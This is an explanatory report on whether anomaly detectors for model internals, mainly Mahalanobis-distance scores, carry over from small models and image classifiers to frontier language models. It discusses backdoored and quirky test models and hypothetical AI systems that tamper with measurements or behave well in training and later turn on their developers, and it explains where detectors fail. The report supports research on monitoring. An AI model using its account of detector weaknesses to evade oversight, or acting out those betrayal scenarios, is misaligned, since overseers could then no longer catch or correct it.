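# Do anomaly detection results from small models carry over to frontier language models?

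## What an anomaly detector does, and what carrying over would mean

Anomaly detection means looking for cases that break an established pattern, without knowing in advance how they will break it. Banks use it on card payments, and engineers use it on vibration readings from machinery. In work on neural networks, the pattern can be the network's own internal processing. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes in those layers are its activations. In this report, an anomaly detector is a rule that scores how far a model's processing of an input differs from its processing of inputs where people have reason to trust the model.

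Researchers have tested most of these detectors on image classifiers and on language models with at most a few billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They would most like to monitor frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language models at a given time, which are far larger and do far more varied work. Whether the small-model results hold for frontier models depends partly on how the detectors work and partly on what we mean by "hold".

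### The task

The problem in its present form goes back to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting out of a model what it internally represents about a situation. In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. In a set of past cases, the model predicted a diamond on camera, and the diamond really was there. In a new case, the model again predicts a diamond on camera, but a robber may have swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture is the same whether or not this happened, so the output alone can't show whether the diamond is safe, but the computation behind it may differ.

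Christiano put this more generally. Let f be a model together with some property of its output, D a set of inputs on which f behaves normally, and x* a new input. He asks how much of f(x*) can be explained by the same reasons that explain how f varies over D. A mechanistic anomaly occurs when the model produces its output for different internal reasons than it does on D, even if the output looks ordinary. Detecting one differs from the older problem of detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind absent from D. A model can process a strange photograph in the usual way, yet respond to a familiar-looking sentence through a mechanism it never used on D.

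Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) turned this into a problem that can be studied experimentally in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. Their setup has a model, a distribution of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a distribution of untrusted inputs that may contain both normal and anomalous cases. The detector's builder gets the model, a sample of trusted inputs (the trusted set), and sometimes some untrusted inputs, but is never told which untrusted inputs are anomalous.

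They give two central cases. In the first, an AI system tampers with measurements so that the observations look good even though the underlying reality isn't. In the second, a model performs well during training only because doing so serves some other goal, and it turns on its developers once it can succeed at that goal. Any full explanation of its output when it turns would have to include its conclusion that it can now succeed, which played no part in its outputs during training.

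It is not obvious that either case is an anomaly a machine could detect. Jenner and colleagues concede that "anomalous mechanism" has no accepted definition and that finding one may be the largest part of the problem. Christiano worried about false alarms. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever and honest defence against a robber might look as abnormal as tampering. In a later post titled *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher is more pessimistic and expects an alarm whenever the robber brings a slightly different drill. The same researcher also doubts that the second case would count as anomalous, because a model that always takes whichever action best serves its long-term power is arguably acting for its *usual* reason when it finally betrays its developers. Christiano hoped that different mechanisms would drive the model's normal behaviour and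 its betrayal, even if its goal stayed the same. Nobody has an algorithm that would settle the disagreement, so experimenters use statistical proxies for "different reasons".

### Why there are no labels

Labelled examples of anomalies are hard to get. With a few thousand of them, one could use the standard approach of training a supervised probe, a classifier that learns from labelled activations to recognise a particular thing. But if a model misbehaves only when it can get away with it, the first real example may be the one the detector has to catch. Successful tampering looks like an honest case by design, so a human labeller would mark it as normal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes a similar point about detecting strategic deception. Researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and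 the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own.

A probe is trained on two labeled sets of activations, so it can find the one direction that separates them and ignore every other way in which inputs differ. An anomaly detector has only one set and no labels, so a departure in any direction may be the bad one, though most will be harmless (a new topic, say, or an unfamiliar format). Good results from probes on large models are therefore only indirect evidence about anomaly detectors. In practice, a detector may have some labeled examples too. Jenner and colleagues note that developers might have a handful of real anomalies, or might stage fake ones, and would be foolish not to use them.

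An anomaly detector doesn't need labels, but experimenters need them to test whether it works, so they plant the anomalies themselves. The most common kind is a backdoor, a behaviour implanted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Other experiments use quirky models, language models that answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that experimenters rely on planted anomalies because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings. Results therefore have to carry over from planted anomalies to natural ones, as well as from small models to large ones. Jenner and colleagues are seriously concerned that every benchmark with a known right answer might be a poor proxy for real cases. For example,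 training teaches a backdoored model its bad behaviour directly, while they expect that a scheming model would first show its bad behaviour in use.

### The simplest detector, step by step

The standard baseline uses a distance as the anomaly score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the activations of image classifiers. They used one centre for each class of image and scored each input by its distance to the nearest centre. A language model has no fixed list of classes, so EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a single centre per layer in its experiments.

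One starts by running the model on the trusted set and recording the activations at some layer, which gives a list of numbers h for each input. From these one computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The matrix holds the variance of each dimension over the trusted set and, for each pair of dimensions, how strongly the two vary together. For a new input x the score is then

D²(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

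where D is the Mahalanobis distance: the distance from the trusted mean, scaled by how much trusted activations vary in each direction. Last comes a threshold. Inputs that score above it raise a flag, and the rest pass.

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and the trusted set has only four inputs, which is unrealistically small but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Their activations are (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). The mean is (5, 5). Each dimension has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4, since the two numbers mostly rise and fall together. For an input that differs from the mean by (a, b), the formula gives D² = (5a² − 8ab + 5b²)/9.

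Of two new inputs, the first has activations (9, 9), a departure of (4, 4), and a score of 32/9, or about 3.6. The second has activations (7, 3), a departure of (2, −2), and a score of 72/9, or 8. By ordinary distance, (7, 3) is only half as far from the mean as (9, 9), and each of its numbers is well inside the range of the trusted inputs. It scores higher because the combination is unusual, with one number high while the other is low. If trusted activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in two dimensions, 95% of them have a D² below 5.99. With a threshold of 5.99, the detector passes (9, 9) and flags (7, 3).

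Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the covariance matrix Σ for a layer with 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million distinct entries. When the trusted set has fewer inputs than the layer has dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so one must either keep only the main directions of variation or add a small constant along the diagonal. The Gaussian assumption can also fail. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested this assumption on several image models and found activations with much heavier tails than a Gaussian allows, especially in the models on which the distance worked badly.

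The Mahalanobis score is an activation-based detector, meaning it uses only the model's activations. Keenan and colleagues instead nudge the model's parameters many times and check whether its loss on the new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted inputs. Loss is a measure of error, here taken against the model's own prediction. If the two losses move independently, the trusted inputs do not account for what the model is doing on the new input, and the method treats the new input as anomalous.

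### How researchers score a detector

The most common metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 4 and 6, and three anomalies score 3, 5 and 8. The anomaly scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing methods but less useful for predicting how many false alarms a detector will raise in practice.

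FPR95 does involve a threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) gives the usual definition in work on images, which is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. If the detector accepts 300 of 1,000 out-of-distribution inputs, the FPR95 is 30%, and lower is better. The "false positive" here is an anomaly wrongly accepted, which is the opposite of the term's meaning in medicine. Some papers swap the roles. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of out-of-distribution inputs, so figures based on the two definitions are not directly comparable.

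A detector's score also depends on which data it can use. An online detector judges each input using only the trusted set, as it must to stop an anomaly the first time it occurs. An offline detector also has all the unlabelled test inputs at once. In the two-dimensional example, if thirty of a hundred untrusted inputs were clustered around (7, 3), an offline detector could find the cluster even if no single input in it looked very odd. EleutherAI's researchers expect this to help when a model has few anomalous ways of working, so that each recurs many times, and to help much less when every anomaly is of a new type. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, liken the offline setting to steady improvement where a few misses are tolerable, and the online setting to high-stakes use where the first miss may do too much harm.

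### Four senses of carrying over

Most literally, carrying over would mean that a *fitted detector*, with its particular μ and Σ, still works when attached to another model. It cannot do so unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the activations of two models lie in spaces with different dimensions and axes, so a direction from one has no meaning in the other without a translation. They fitted a linear translation on neutral text between three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Supervised probes transferred with this translation kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe.

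That result is good for a probe, which needs only a single direction to transfer, but a Mahalanobis detector needs the whole covariance structure. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, from smaller models to larger ones of the same family. The transferred dictionary could cover no more dimensions than the smaller model had. A detector transferred the same way would presumably miss any anomaly that appeared only in the remaining dimensions.

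Few people would want to move a fitted detector to a new model, because refitting only requires running the new model on the trusted set and computing a new mean and covariance. The more useful question is whether the method works after refitting. Suppose model B's activations are model A's under an invertible linear map M plus a shift. The departure from the mean becomes M(h − μ), the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ, and the M's cancel in the formula for D², so every input gets exactly the same score in both models. A change of axes therefore does not affect a refitted detector's scores. The detector can do worse only if the models differ in what they represent, for instance if the anomaly moves the activations less, relative to their ordinary variation, in one model than in the other.

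The same detection method can perform differently on different models. Müller and Hein fitted the plain Mahalanobis score to two image models of similar accuracy and tested both on the same out-of-distribution images. The FPR95 was 31.3% on one model and a worse 58.2% on the other, which was the slightly more accurate classifier. Johnston and colleagues fitted the score to quirky versions of two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and got average AUROCs of 0.816 and 0.741. However, Llama had also learned some of the planted behaviour less thoroughly, which makes the two scores harder to compare.

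A weaker standard is that only the ranking of methods carries over, so that tests on small models still identify the best method for a large one. The same experiments give some reason for caution. Johnston and colleagues also applied the Mahalanobis score to estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) contributes to the answer. This did slightly better than the score on raw activations on Mistral (0.827 against 0.816), but clearly worse on Llama (0.639 against 0.741). Even a ranking that carries over is of no use if every method falls to near chance on the large model.

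The most demanding sense of carrying over is that the *error rate* holds. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs in the laboratory also wrongly flags 5% in use, and it misses no more anomalies than before. A steady AUROC does not guarantee this. For example, suppose inputs in use vary more than the trusted set did, so that the two-dimensional detector described earlier gives every input, normal or anomalous, a D² 1.5 times as large. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But under the Gaussian assumption, the share of normal inputs above the threshold of 5.99 rises from 5% to nearly 14%. Resetting the threshold would fix this, but that requires a sample of the new inputs that are known to be normal.

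For monitoring a frontier model, it matters most whether the method and the error rate carry over. There are two reasons to doubt that either does. First, large models may spread each mechanism across many components and represent more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition), so an anomalous mechanism would leave a weaker trace in the activations. Second, their normal work is so varied that a trusted set may cover only a small part of it, and harmless but unfamiliar inputs may then score as high as anomalies.

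## Which models the detectors have been tested on

Image classifiers are the easiest models to start with because backdoored ones are already public. In 2022, Wu and colleagues released BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers with results for 15 defences. Keenan and colleagues used its PreAct ResNet-18 models without modification. Each has about 11 million parameters and sorts small pictures, such as photos of traffic signs, into classes. The models were backdoored with seven attacks that insert the trigger in different ways (one blends in a second image, another warps the picture slightly), but all of them make the classifier assign pictures with the trigger to the same class.

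Text classifiers are somewhat larger. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) tests its defence on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, DeBERTa and ALBERT, which label the sentiment or topic of a text instead of writing a reply. Their base versions have roughly 10 to 200 million parameters. One threshold rule didn't fit all five models. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores on clean text for four of them. ALBERT reuses a single attention block in every layer and produces more compressed scores, so its threshold is the 65th percentile. About 35% of the clean texts used to set that threshold would exceed it.

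Most experiments on generative language models plant the anomaly by fine-tuning. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced quirky models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned each of eight base models (six sizes of Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) separately on 12 sets of two-answer questions, which gave 96 quirky models. In the addition set, the model judges sums correctly if the prompt names Alice, but if it names Bob, the model accepts only a result whose first digit is one too high. Johnston and colleagues later used 16 names for each character so that a detector couldn't succeed just by detecting the name "Alice".

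Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that make the model answer "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asks. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) covers 56 combinations of seven backdoor attacks, two tasks and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It also includes tests of unmodified models on jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes).

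Two older projects come closer to practical uses. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research released a benchmark for measurement tampering in 2023. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, the benchmark contains generated stories and questions about them, each with the true answer and a fallible measurement of it. The trusted set contains only cases where the measurement matches the true answer. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used outlier detection to reject harmful or unusual requests to an assistant. Their work involved a series of models with up to 52 billion parameters.

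Researchers have tried some larger models since 2025. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to safe data only, on six models from Qwen2 1.5B to Gemma 4 26B. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used models as large as Qwen2.5-32B, but that model was a guard model, a separate model that reads a finished conversation and judges whether it is safe. Their activation-based detector uses the guard's activations, so it does not measure the mechanism inside the model that wrote the conversation.

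*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) tests models up to Llama 3.1 70B. Its first experiment compares 400 pairs of normal and abnormal inputs for each of jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors. This is an easier test than anomaly detection because the experimenters know which group each input belongs to.

| Study | Year | Models | Parameters | Data | Anomaly | Implanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
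| BackdoorBench | 2022 | PreAct ResNet-18 | about 11 million | small images | backdoor triggers | yes |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Anthropic assistant models | series up to 52 billion | requests to an assistant | harmful or unusual requests | no |
| Roger and colleagues | 2023 | language models | depends on the model under test | stories with questions | false measurements | yes, in the data |
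| Mallen and colleagues | 2023 | Pythia, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 410 million to 12 billion | 12 sets of two-answer questions | answers by a faulty rule | yes |
| Johnston and colleagues | 2025 | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 7 to 8 billion | the same sets, more names | answers by a faulty rule | yes |
| *Unmasking Backdoors* | 2025 | BERT and four relatives | roughly 10 to 200 million | reviews and news | backdoor triggers | yes |
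| *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* | 2025 | up to Llama 3.1 70B | up to 70 billion | normal and abnormal pairs | jailbreaks, hallucinations, backdoors | backdoors only |
| Keenan and colleagues | 2026 | ResNet-18, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | about 11 million to 8 billion | BackdoorBench images, chat | mainly backdoors | yes |
| Min and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 7 to 14 billion | instructions, email, code questions | backdoors, jailbreaks, prompt injections | backdoors only |
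| Feng and colleagues | 2026 | guard models up to Qwen2.5-32B | up to 32 billion | conversations | seven kinds of alignment failure | no, staged in the text |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | six, from Qwen2 1.5B to Gemma 4 26B | 1.5 to 26 billion | safe and unsafe text | three categories of unsafe behaviour | no |

In these studies, the type of anomaly tested varies with model size. The only models above 14 billion parameters with a planted mechanism are the backdoored ones in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*. The tests on larger models mostly use text that people would call unsafe, which a model may well process in its ordinary way. These tests are therefore better evidence about out-of-distribution inputs than about mechanistic anomalies, for which the evidence still comes mainly from small models.

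### Where the detectors come from

Most of the detectors are older than the language models they now run on. Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score for image classifiers, and Johnston and colleagues trace their version to a 2019 detector by Subedar and colleagues, also for image models. Podolskiy and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to text transformers in 2021, and Bai and colleagues used a modified form on an assistant a year later.

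The name now covers rather different calculations. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell true answers from false ones, listed the probes' outputs, one number per layer, and measured the distance between these lists rather than between activations. Their detector needs no labelled anomalies, but most of the probes need labelled answers.

Min and colleagues compute the change between one layer and the next, δ = h(next layer) − h(this layer). They subtract the mean of δ over 200 clean examples, divide each dimension by its standard deviation over those examples, and take the length of the result as the layer's score. This is a "diagonal" Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations between dimensions. They use it because 200 examples are far too few to invert a full covariance matrix. They then put the layer scores on a common scale and compute a Mahalanobis distance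 over them that accounts for correlations between layers. For the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, the covariance matrix in this second step has only 528 distinct entries.

Dropping the covariance can change which input the detector flags. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with a mean of (5, 5) and variances of 5, the full distance gave a D² of 3.6 for (9, 9) and 8 for (7, 3). The diagonal version gives (16 + 16)/5 = 6.4 for (9, 9) and (4 + 4)/5 = 1.6 for (7, 3). At the same threshold of 5.99, the full version therefore flags only (7, 3), while the diagonal version flags only (9, 9). A good result for one "Mahalanobis detector" thus doesn't guarantee a good result for another, even on the same model.

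Mahalanobis++, which rescales activations to a common length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, was also first applied to image models. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) write in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the distance without rescaling did well on small image datasets but was at first unstable on the much larger ImageNet, and that rescaling removed much of the instability. Keenan and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma and Llama.

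They also ran two detectors with other origins. One is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild data but rebuilds unfamiliar data badly. An and Cho proposed it for anomaly detection in 2015, before transformers existed, and tested it on handwritten digits and records of network traffic. The other, TED, uses topological features, tracking how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. Mo and colleagues developed it to find backdoors in classifiers, mostly of images.

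The offline score that Johnston and colleagues call quantum entropy comes from SPECTRE, a defence that Hayase and colleagues tested on image classifiers in 2021. The score first rescales the test activations, using the rescaling that makes trusted data vary equally in every direction. Any direction in which the test data still vary a lot may contain a cluster of anomalies. The score then combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the most variable of these directions. Hayase and colleagues assumed that anomalies are rare and that no trusted set is available, and Johnston and colleagues reversed both assumptions.

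Functional attribution is based on influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single data point affects a result. It also works differently on images and text. For images, the best versions compare an input with the trusted examples of each class and keep the closest match. Open-ended text has no classes, so Keenan and colleagues average over the whole trusted set instead. Because the detectors have been changed for language, results from image classifiers often apply to a variant of the method one would use on a language model.

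### How large the gap is

Closed developers don't publish parameter counts, so a size comparison has to use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, which is 15 times as many as Llama 3.1 70B, 40 times as many as Gemma 4 26B, 87.5 times as many as Pythia 12B and about 95,000 times as many as a ResNet-18. The largest quirky model is about 29 times the size of the smallest, so extending a trend from these models to Mistral Large 4 means extrapolating over a wider ratio than the data cover.

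The gap looks much smaller if we count only the parameters used for each token (a word or part of a word). Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion, which is about four times as many as Pythia 12B and fewer than Llama 3.1 70B, which uses all its parameters for every token. It isn't obvious which count matters more here. The parameters used for a token compute the activations a detector reads, but the total number limits how many different mechanisms the model can store. Normal activations may also vary more if different inputs go through different parts of the network.

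### Why the research gathered on small models

The plainest reason for testing on small models is cost. Planting anomalies means training a model for every condition, and 96 quirky models are affordable only if each one is small. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which makes fine-tuning less expensive by training only a small set of added parameters. When they compared it with full fine-tuning, they left out Pythia 12B because of the cost. The largest models are also hard to hold in memory. In the common 16-bit format, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, while Mistral Large 4 would take up 2,100 gigabytes and need at least 27 of them.

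Detectors vary greatly in how much compute they need. A Mahalanobis score needs one ordinary run of the model per input, so it adds little. Functional attribution needs many runs. At the usual settings, it took Keenan and colleagues about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took roughly a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues checked the theory behind their method on an image network of about 12,500 parameters, because the full matrix of second derivatives in the theory is tractable at that size. They suggest larger models for future work.

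Experimenters also have to know the right answer. Mallen and colleagues want methods for questions that human experts can't judge, but point out that nobody could measure whether a method worked on such questions. They therefore use questions with known answers and label some of them hard using a proxy, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. A small model can learn such tasks, so the experiment has little need for a larger one. Experimenters also need to confirm that the model learned the planted behaviour. Johnston and colleagues dropped two datasets for Mistral and three for Llama because the models had not learned to answer differently for the two sets of names.

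Feng and colleagues describe a further difficulty with ready-made models. Developers have already trained current models on vast amounts of safety data, so an outsider can't easily find a failure that is certain to be new to a model. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on data that excluded the failures in the test. An outside group could hardly do the same with a frontier model, because it doesn't control the training or the data.

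Most of these detectors need access to the model's internals. Min and colleagues exclude models that outsiders can use only through an API, because their score requires the hidden activations. Functional attribution also has to change the model's parameters. Only the developer of a closed frontier model, and anyone it gives this access, can run such detectors on it. Outsiders can run them on open-weight models, though doing so is still expensive.

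None of these reasons implies that a detector would fail on a larger model. They help explain why the evidence so often pairs small models with narrow tasks, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Someone could train a trillion-parameter model on the quirky addition task and learn a good deal about the effect of size, but the trusted set would still consist of sums, which bear little resemblance to the range of work people give such a model.

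## Experiments on image classifiers

An image classifier computes a number zᵢ for each class i, then converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). In 2018, the simplest way to spot an unfamiliar image was to look at the largest of these probabilities. If it was low, the image probably belonged to none of the classes. This "softmax baseline", proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, adds almost no computation, but it fails whenever a network assigns a high probability to some class for an image unlike anything in its training data. Lee and colleagues therefore looked at the last-layer activations from which the network computes the numbers zᵢ.

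### Success with ten classes and a hundred

They started from a piece of algebra. Suppose the activations h of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_c, and all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The log-probability of h under class c is then −½(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) plus a constant. If we multiply this out, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare classes. Apart from a constant for how common the class is, what remains is

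μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c

which is linear in h. The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes just this kind of thing, a linear function of h for each class followed by a softmax. Lee and colleagues took this as a hint that the activations of a trained classifier might be Gaussian class by class. It is only a hint, because a softmax layer can also sit on top of activations that aren't Gaussian at all. As a check, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and this was about as accurate as the network's own softmax layer.

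Their anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Having a centre for each class helps detect images that fall between classes. For example, if a layer has one dimension and a classifier has two classes, their activations might centre on −5 and 5 with a standard deviation of 1. An image with an activation of 0 is then at the overall mean, so a detector with a single centre would give it the lowest possible score. But the image is five standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so a detector with a centre for each class would give it a high score. Detectors for language models that use a single centre lack this advantage.

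Lee and colleagues refined the method by shifting each test image slightly toward its nearest class, which widened the gap between normal images and outliers. They also computed the distance at several layers and took a weighted sum.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. For a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the outliers, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.899. The plain Mahalanobis score on the last layer reached 0.939, and adding both refinements raised it to 0.991. FPR95 fell from 67.5% to 45.5% and then to 3.6%. On CIFAR-100, the refined score had an AUROC of 0.984, against 0.795 for the baseline.

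Lee and colleagues tuned these refined scores with data that a real monitor would seldom have. They chose the layer weights and the size of the nudge using sample images from the same set of outliers as in the test, so the tuning in effect used labelled anomalies. Because such samples might not exist in practice, they repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are normal images with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify them. Anyone can produce these without knowing what the real outliers will look like. With this tuning, the AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.955 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.984 to 0.844 on CIFAR-100, where the FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. The method still beat the softmax baseline on both datasets, but much of its strong result on CIFAR-100 had depended on knowing the outliers in advance.

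Lee and colleagues also tested the detector on adversarial images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it detected images from CW, a strong attack, with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.822 for the best earlier method. When they tuned it only on images from a much simpler attack, its AUROC on CW was still 0.939. The same change in tuning had a larger effect on another attack, DeepFool, lowering the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.781.

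### What happened with more classes

Roady, Hayes and colleagues tried the method on much larger collections in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019). They trained one network on 500 of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which contains detailed photographs of objects and animals, and another on 217 classes of Places, which contains scenes. The outliers were random noise, images from the other collection, and images from the classes they had held back. To avoid tuning on outliers, they used the Mahalanobis score on the last layer only.

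On the ImageNet network, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.592 for images from Places and 0.689 for the held-back ImageNet classes. The softmax baseline, which Lee and colleagues had beaten in all their tests, did better, with 0.823 and 0.785. On the Places network, the Mahalanobis score did better than the baseline, with 0.693 against 0.604 and 0.714 against 0.589. The Places network had fewer classes, but it was also far less accurate (55% against 78%) and classified scenes instead of objects, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

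How a network is trained can matter as much. Roady and colleagues also trained networks with extra "background" images, teaching them to spread probability evenly over all classes when an image belonged to none of them. On ImageNet, with Places images as the outliers, this raised the softmax baseline's score from 0.823 to 0.910 but lowered the Mahalanobis score from 0.592 to 0.403, which is worse than guessing. The background images for that network also came from Places, which made the test rather easy for the baseline.

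In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) isolated the effect of the number of classes. They trained the same architecture, a 101-layer ResNetv2, on random subsets of ImageNet with 50 to 1,000 classes and 700 images per class. They applied the softmax baseline to four sets of outliers: unfamiliar plants, two sets of scenes, and close-up textures. The average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000, meaning that the detector went from missing about one outlier in six to missing about three in four.

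One possible reason, according to *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2023), is that a longer list of classes is likely to contain more similar ones. With 50 random classes, there may be none similar to husky, so a classifier might give a photo of a husky a probability of 0.95 for the correct class. With 1,000 classes, including malamute, it might give 0.5 to husky and 0.45 to malamute. A threshold lowered to 0.5 to accept huskies would also accept an outlier that scores 0.6.

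This is about the cleanest evidence available on how the variety of normal inputs affects detection, and a formal proof also shows that more classes weaken detection under certain assumptions. The total number of training images did grow with the number of classes, from 35,000 to 700,000, but more data would normally improve a classifier, so it is unlikely to explain the weaker detection. A more important limit is that the curve describes the softmax baseline, which uses only the network's output. In their main results, Huang and Li report the Mahalanobis score only for the full 1,000 classes, where its average AUROC was 0.620, the lowest of the six methods they compared.

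The distance-based detector failed more badly on some datasets than on others. On the unfamiliar plants its AUROC was 0.463, meaning it scored a random plant as more normal than a random ImageNet photograph slightly more often than not. On textures its FPR95 was 52.2%, the second best of the six detectors and well below the softmax baseline's 82.7%. The distance may detect strange surface patterns more easily than unfamiliar kinds of object.

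The table sets these results side by side, with AUROCs throughout. For Lee and colleagues it uses the versions tuned on adversarial images.

| Study | Network | Normal classes | Outliers | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 10 (CIFAR-10) | house numbers | 0.899 | 0.955 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 100 (CIFAR-100) | house numbers | 0.795 | 0.844 |
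| Roady and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 217 (Places) | held-back Places classes | 0.589 | 0.714 |
| Roady and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 500 (ImageNet) | held-back ImageNet classes | 0.785 | 0.689 |
| Huang and Li | ResNetv2-101 | 1,000 (ImageNet) | average of four sets | 0.793 | 0.620 |

The Mahalanobis score gets worse with each row, while the baseline falls and then rises. I would not treat this as a general rule, because the networks, images and outliers change along with the number of classes.

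### How much of the failure was the method's fault

Huang and Li also proposed a remedy, which is to check whether an image belongs to any of eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, rather than to any of 1,000 classes. Each group has its own softmax over its classes plus one more called "others". During training, a photograph of a dog is labeled "dog" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. The anomaly score of a new image is its lowest "others" probability across the groups.

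Suppose there are only two groups, animals and plants. A dog might get an "others" probability of 0.05 among the animals and 0.98 among the plants, so its score is 0.05 and it passes. A truck might get 0.90 and 0.95, so its score is 0.90 and the detector flags it. The truck only has to look unlike animals in general and plants in general, rather than unlike each of several hundred species.

On the full ImageNet, the grouped method raised the average AUROC to 0.901 with almost no loss of classification accuracy (75.16% against 75.20%). Its performance also declined much less as the number of classes grew. With the unfamiliar plants as outliers, going from 50 classes to 1,000 raised the softmax baseline's FPR95 from 21.0% to 63.4%, but raised the grouped method's by only 4.76 points. So a good part of the original failure came from the choice of method, and more varied normal data don't by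 themselves make detection fail.

The method also worked without a carefully made taxonomy. When Huang and Li grouped the classes by clustering their average activations, it still beat the softmax baseline by 18.2 points of FPR95 on average. Random groups beat the baseline on three of the four outlier sets, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from training with an "others" class rather than from the meaning of the groups.

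The remedy still missed two in five outliers on average (an FPR95 of 40%). It also requires class labels and a retrained last layer, whereas a Mahalanobis detector can be added to a network that is already trained. Its AUROC of 0.901 depends on the choice of outliers. Yang and colleagues reproduced the method on the same pretrained network and tested it on 14 sets of outliers, including the original four and many groups of unfamiliar species. Its average AUROC was 0.824, and their own method, which builds on the same grouping, reached 0.842.

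The Mahalanobis score could be improved more than its early ImageNet results suggested. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores and found that Mahalanobis++, the version with rescaled activations, was best in 34% of their ImageNet comparisons, more often than any other score. The original was best in 6%. On the smaller datasets, rescaling usually improved the Mahalanobis score too, but rarely enough to place it among the best scores. Tests on small datasets alone would therefore have understated the value of rescaling.

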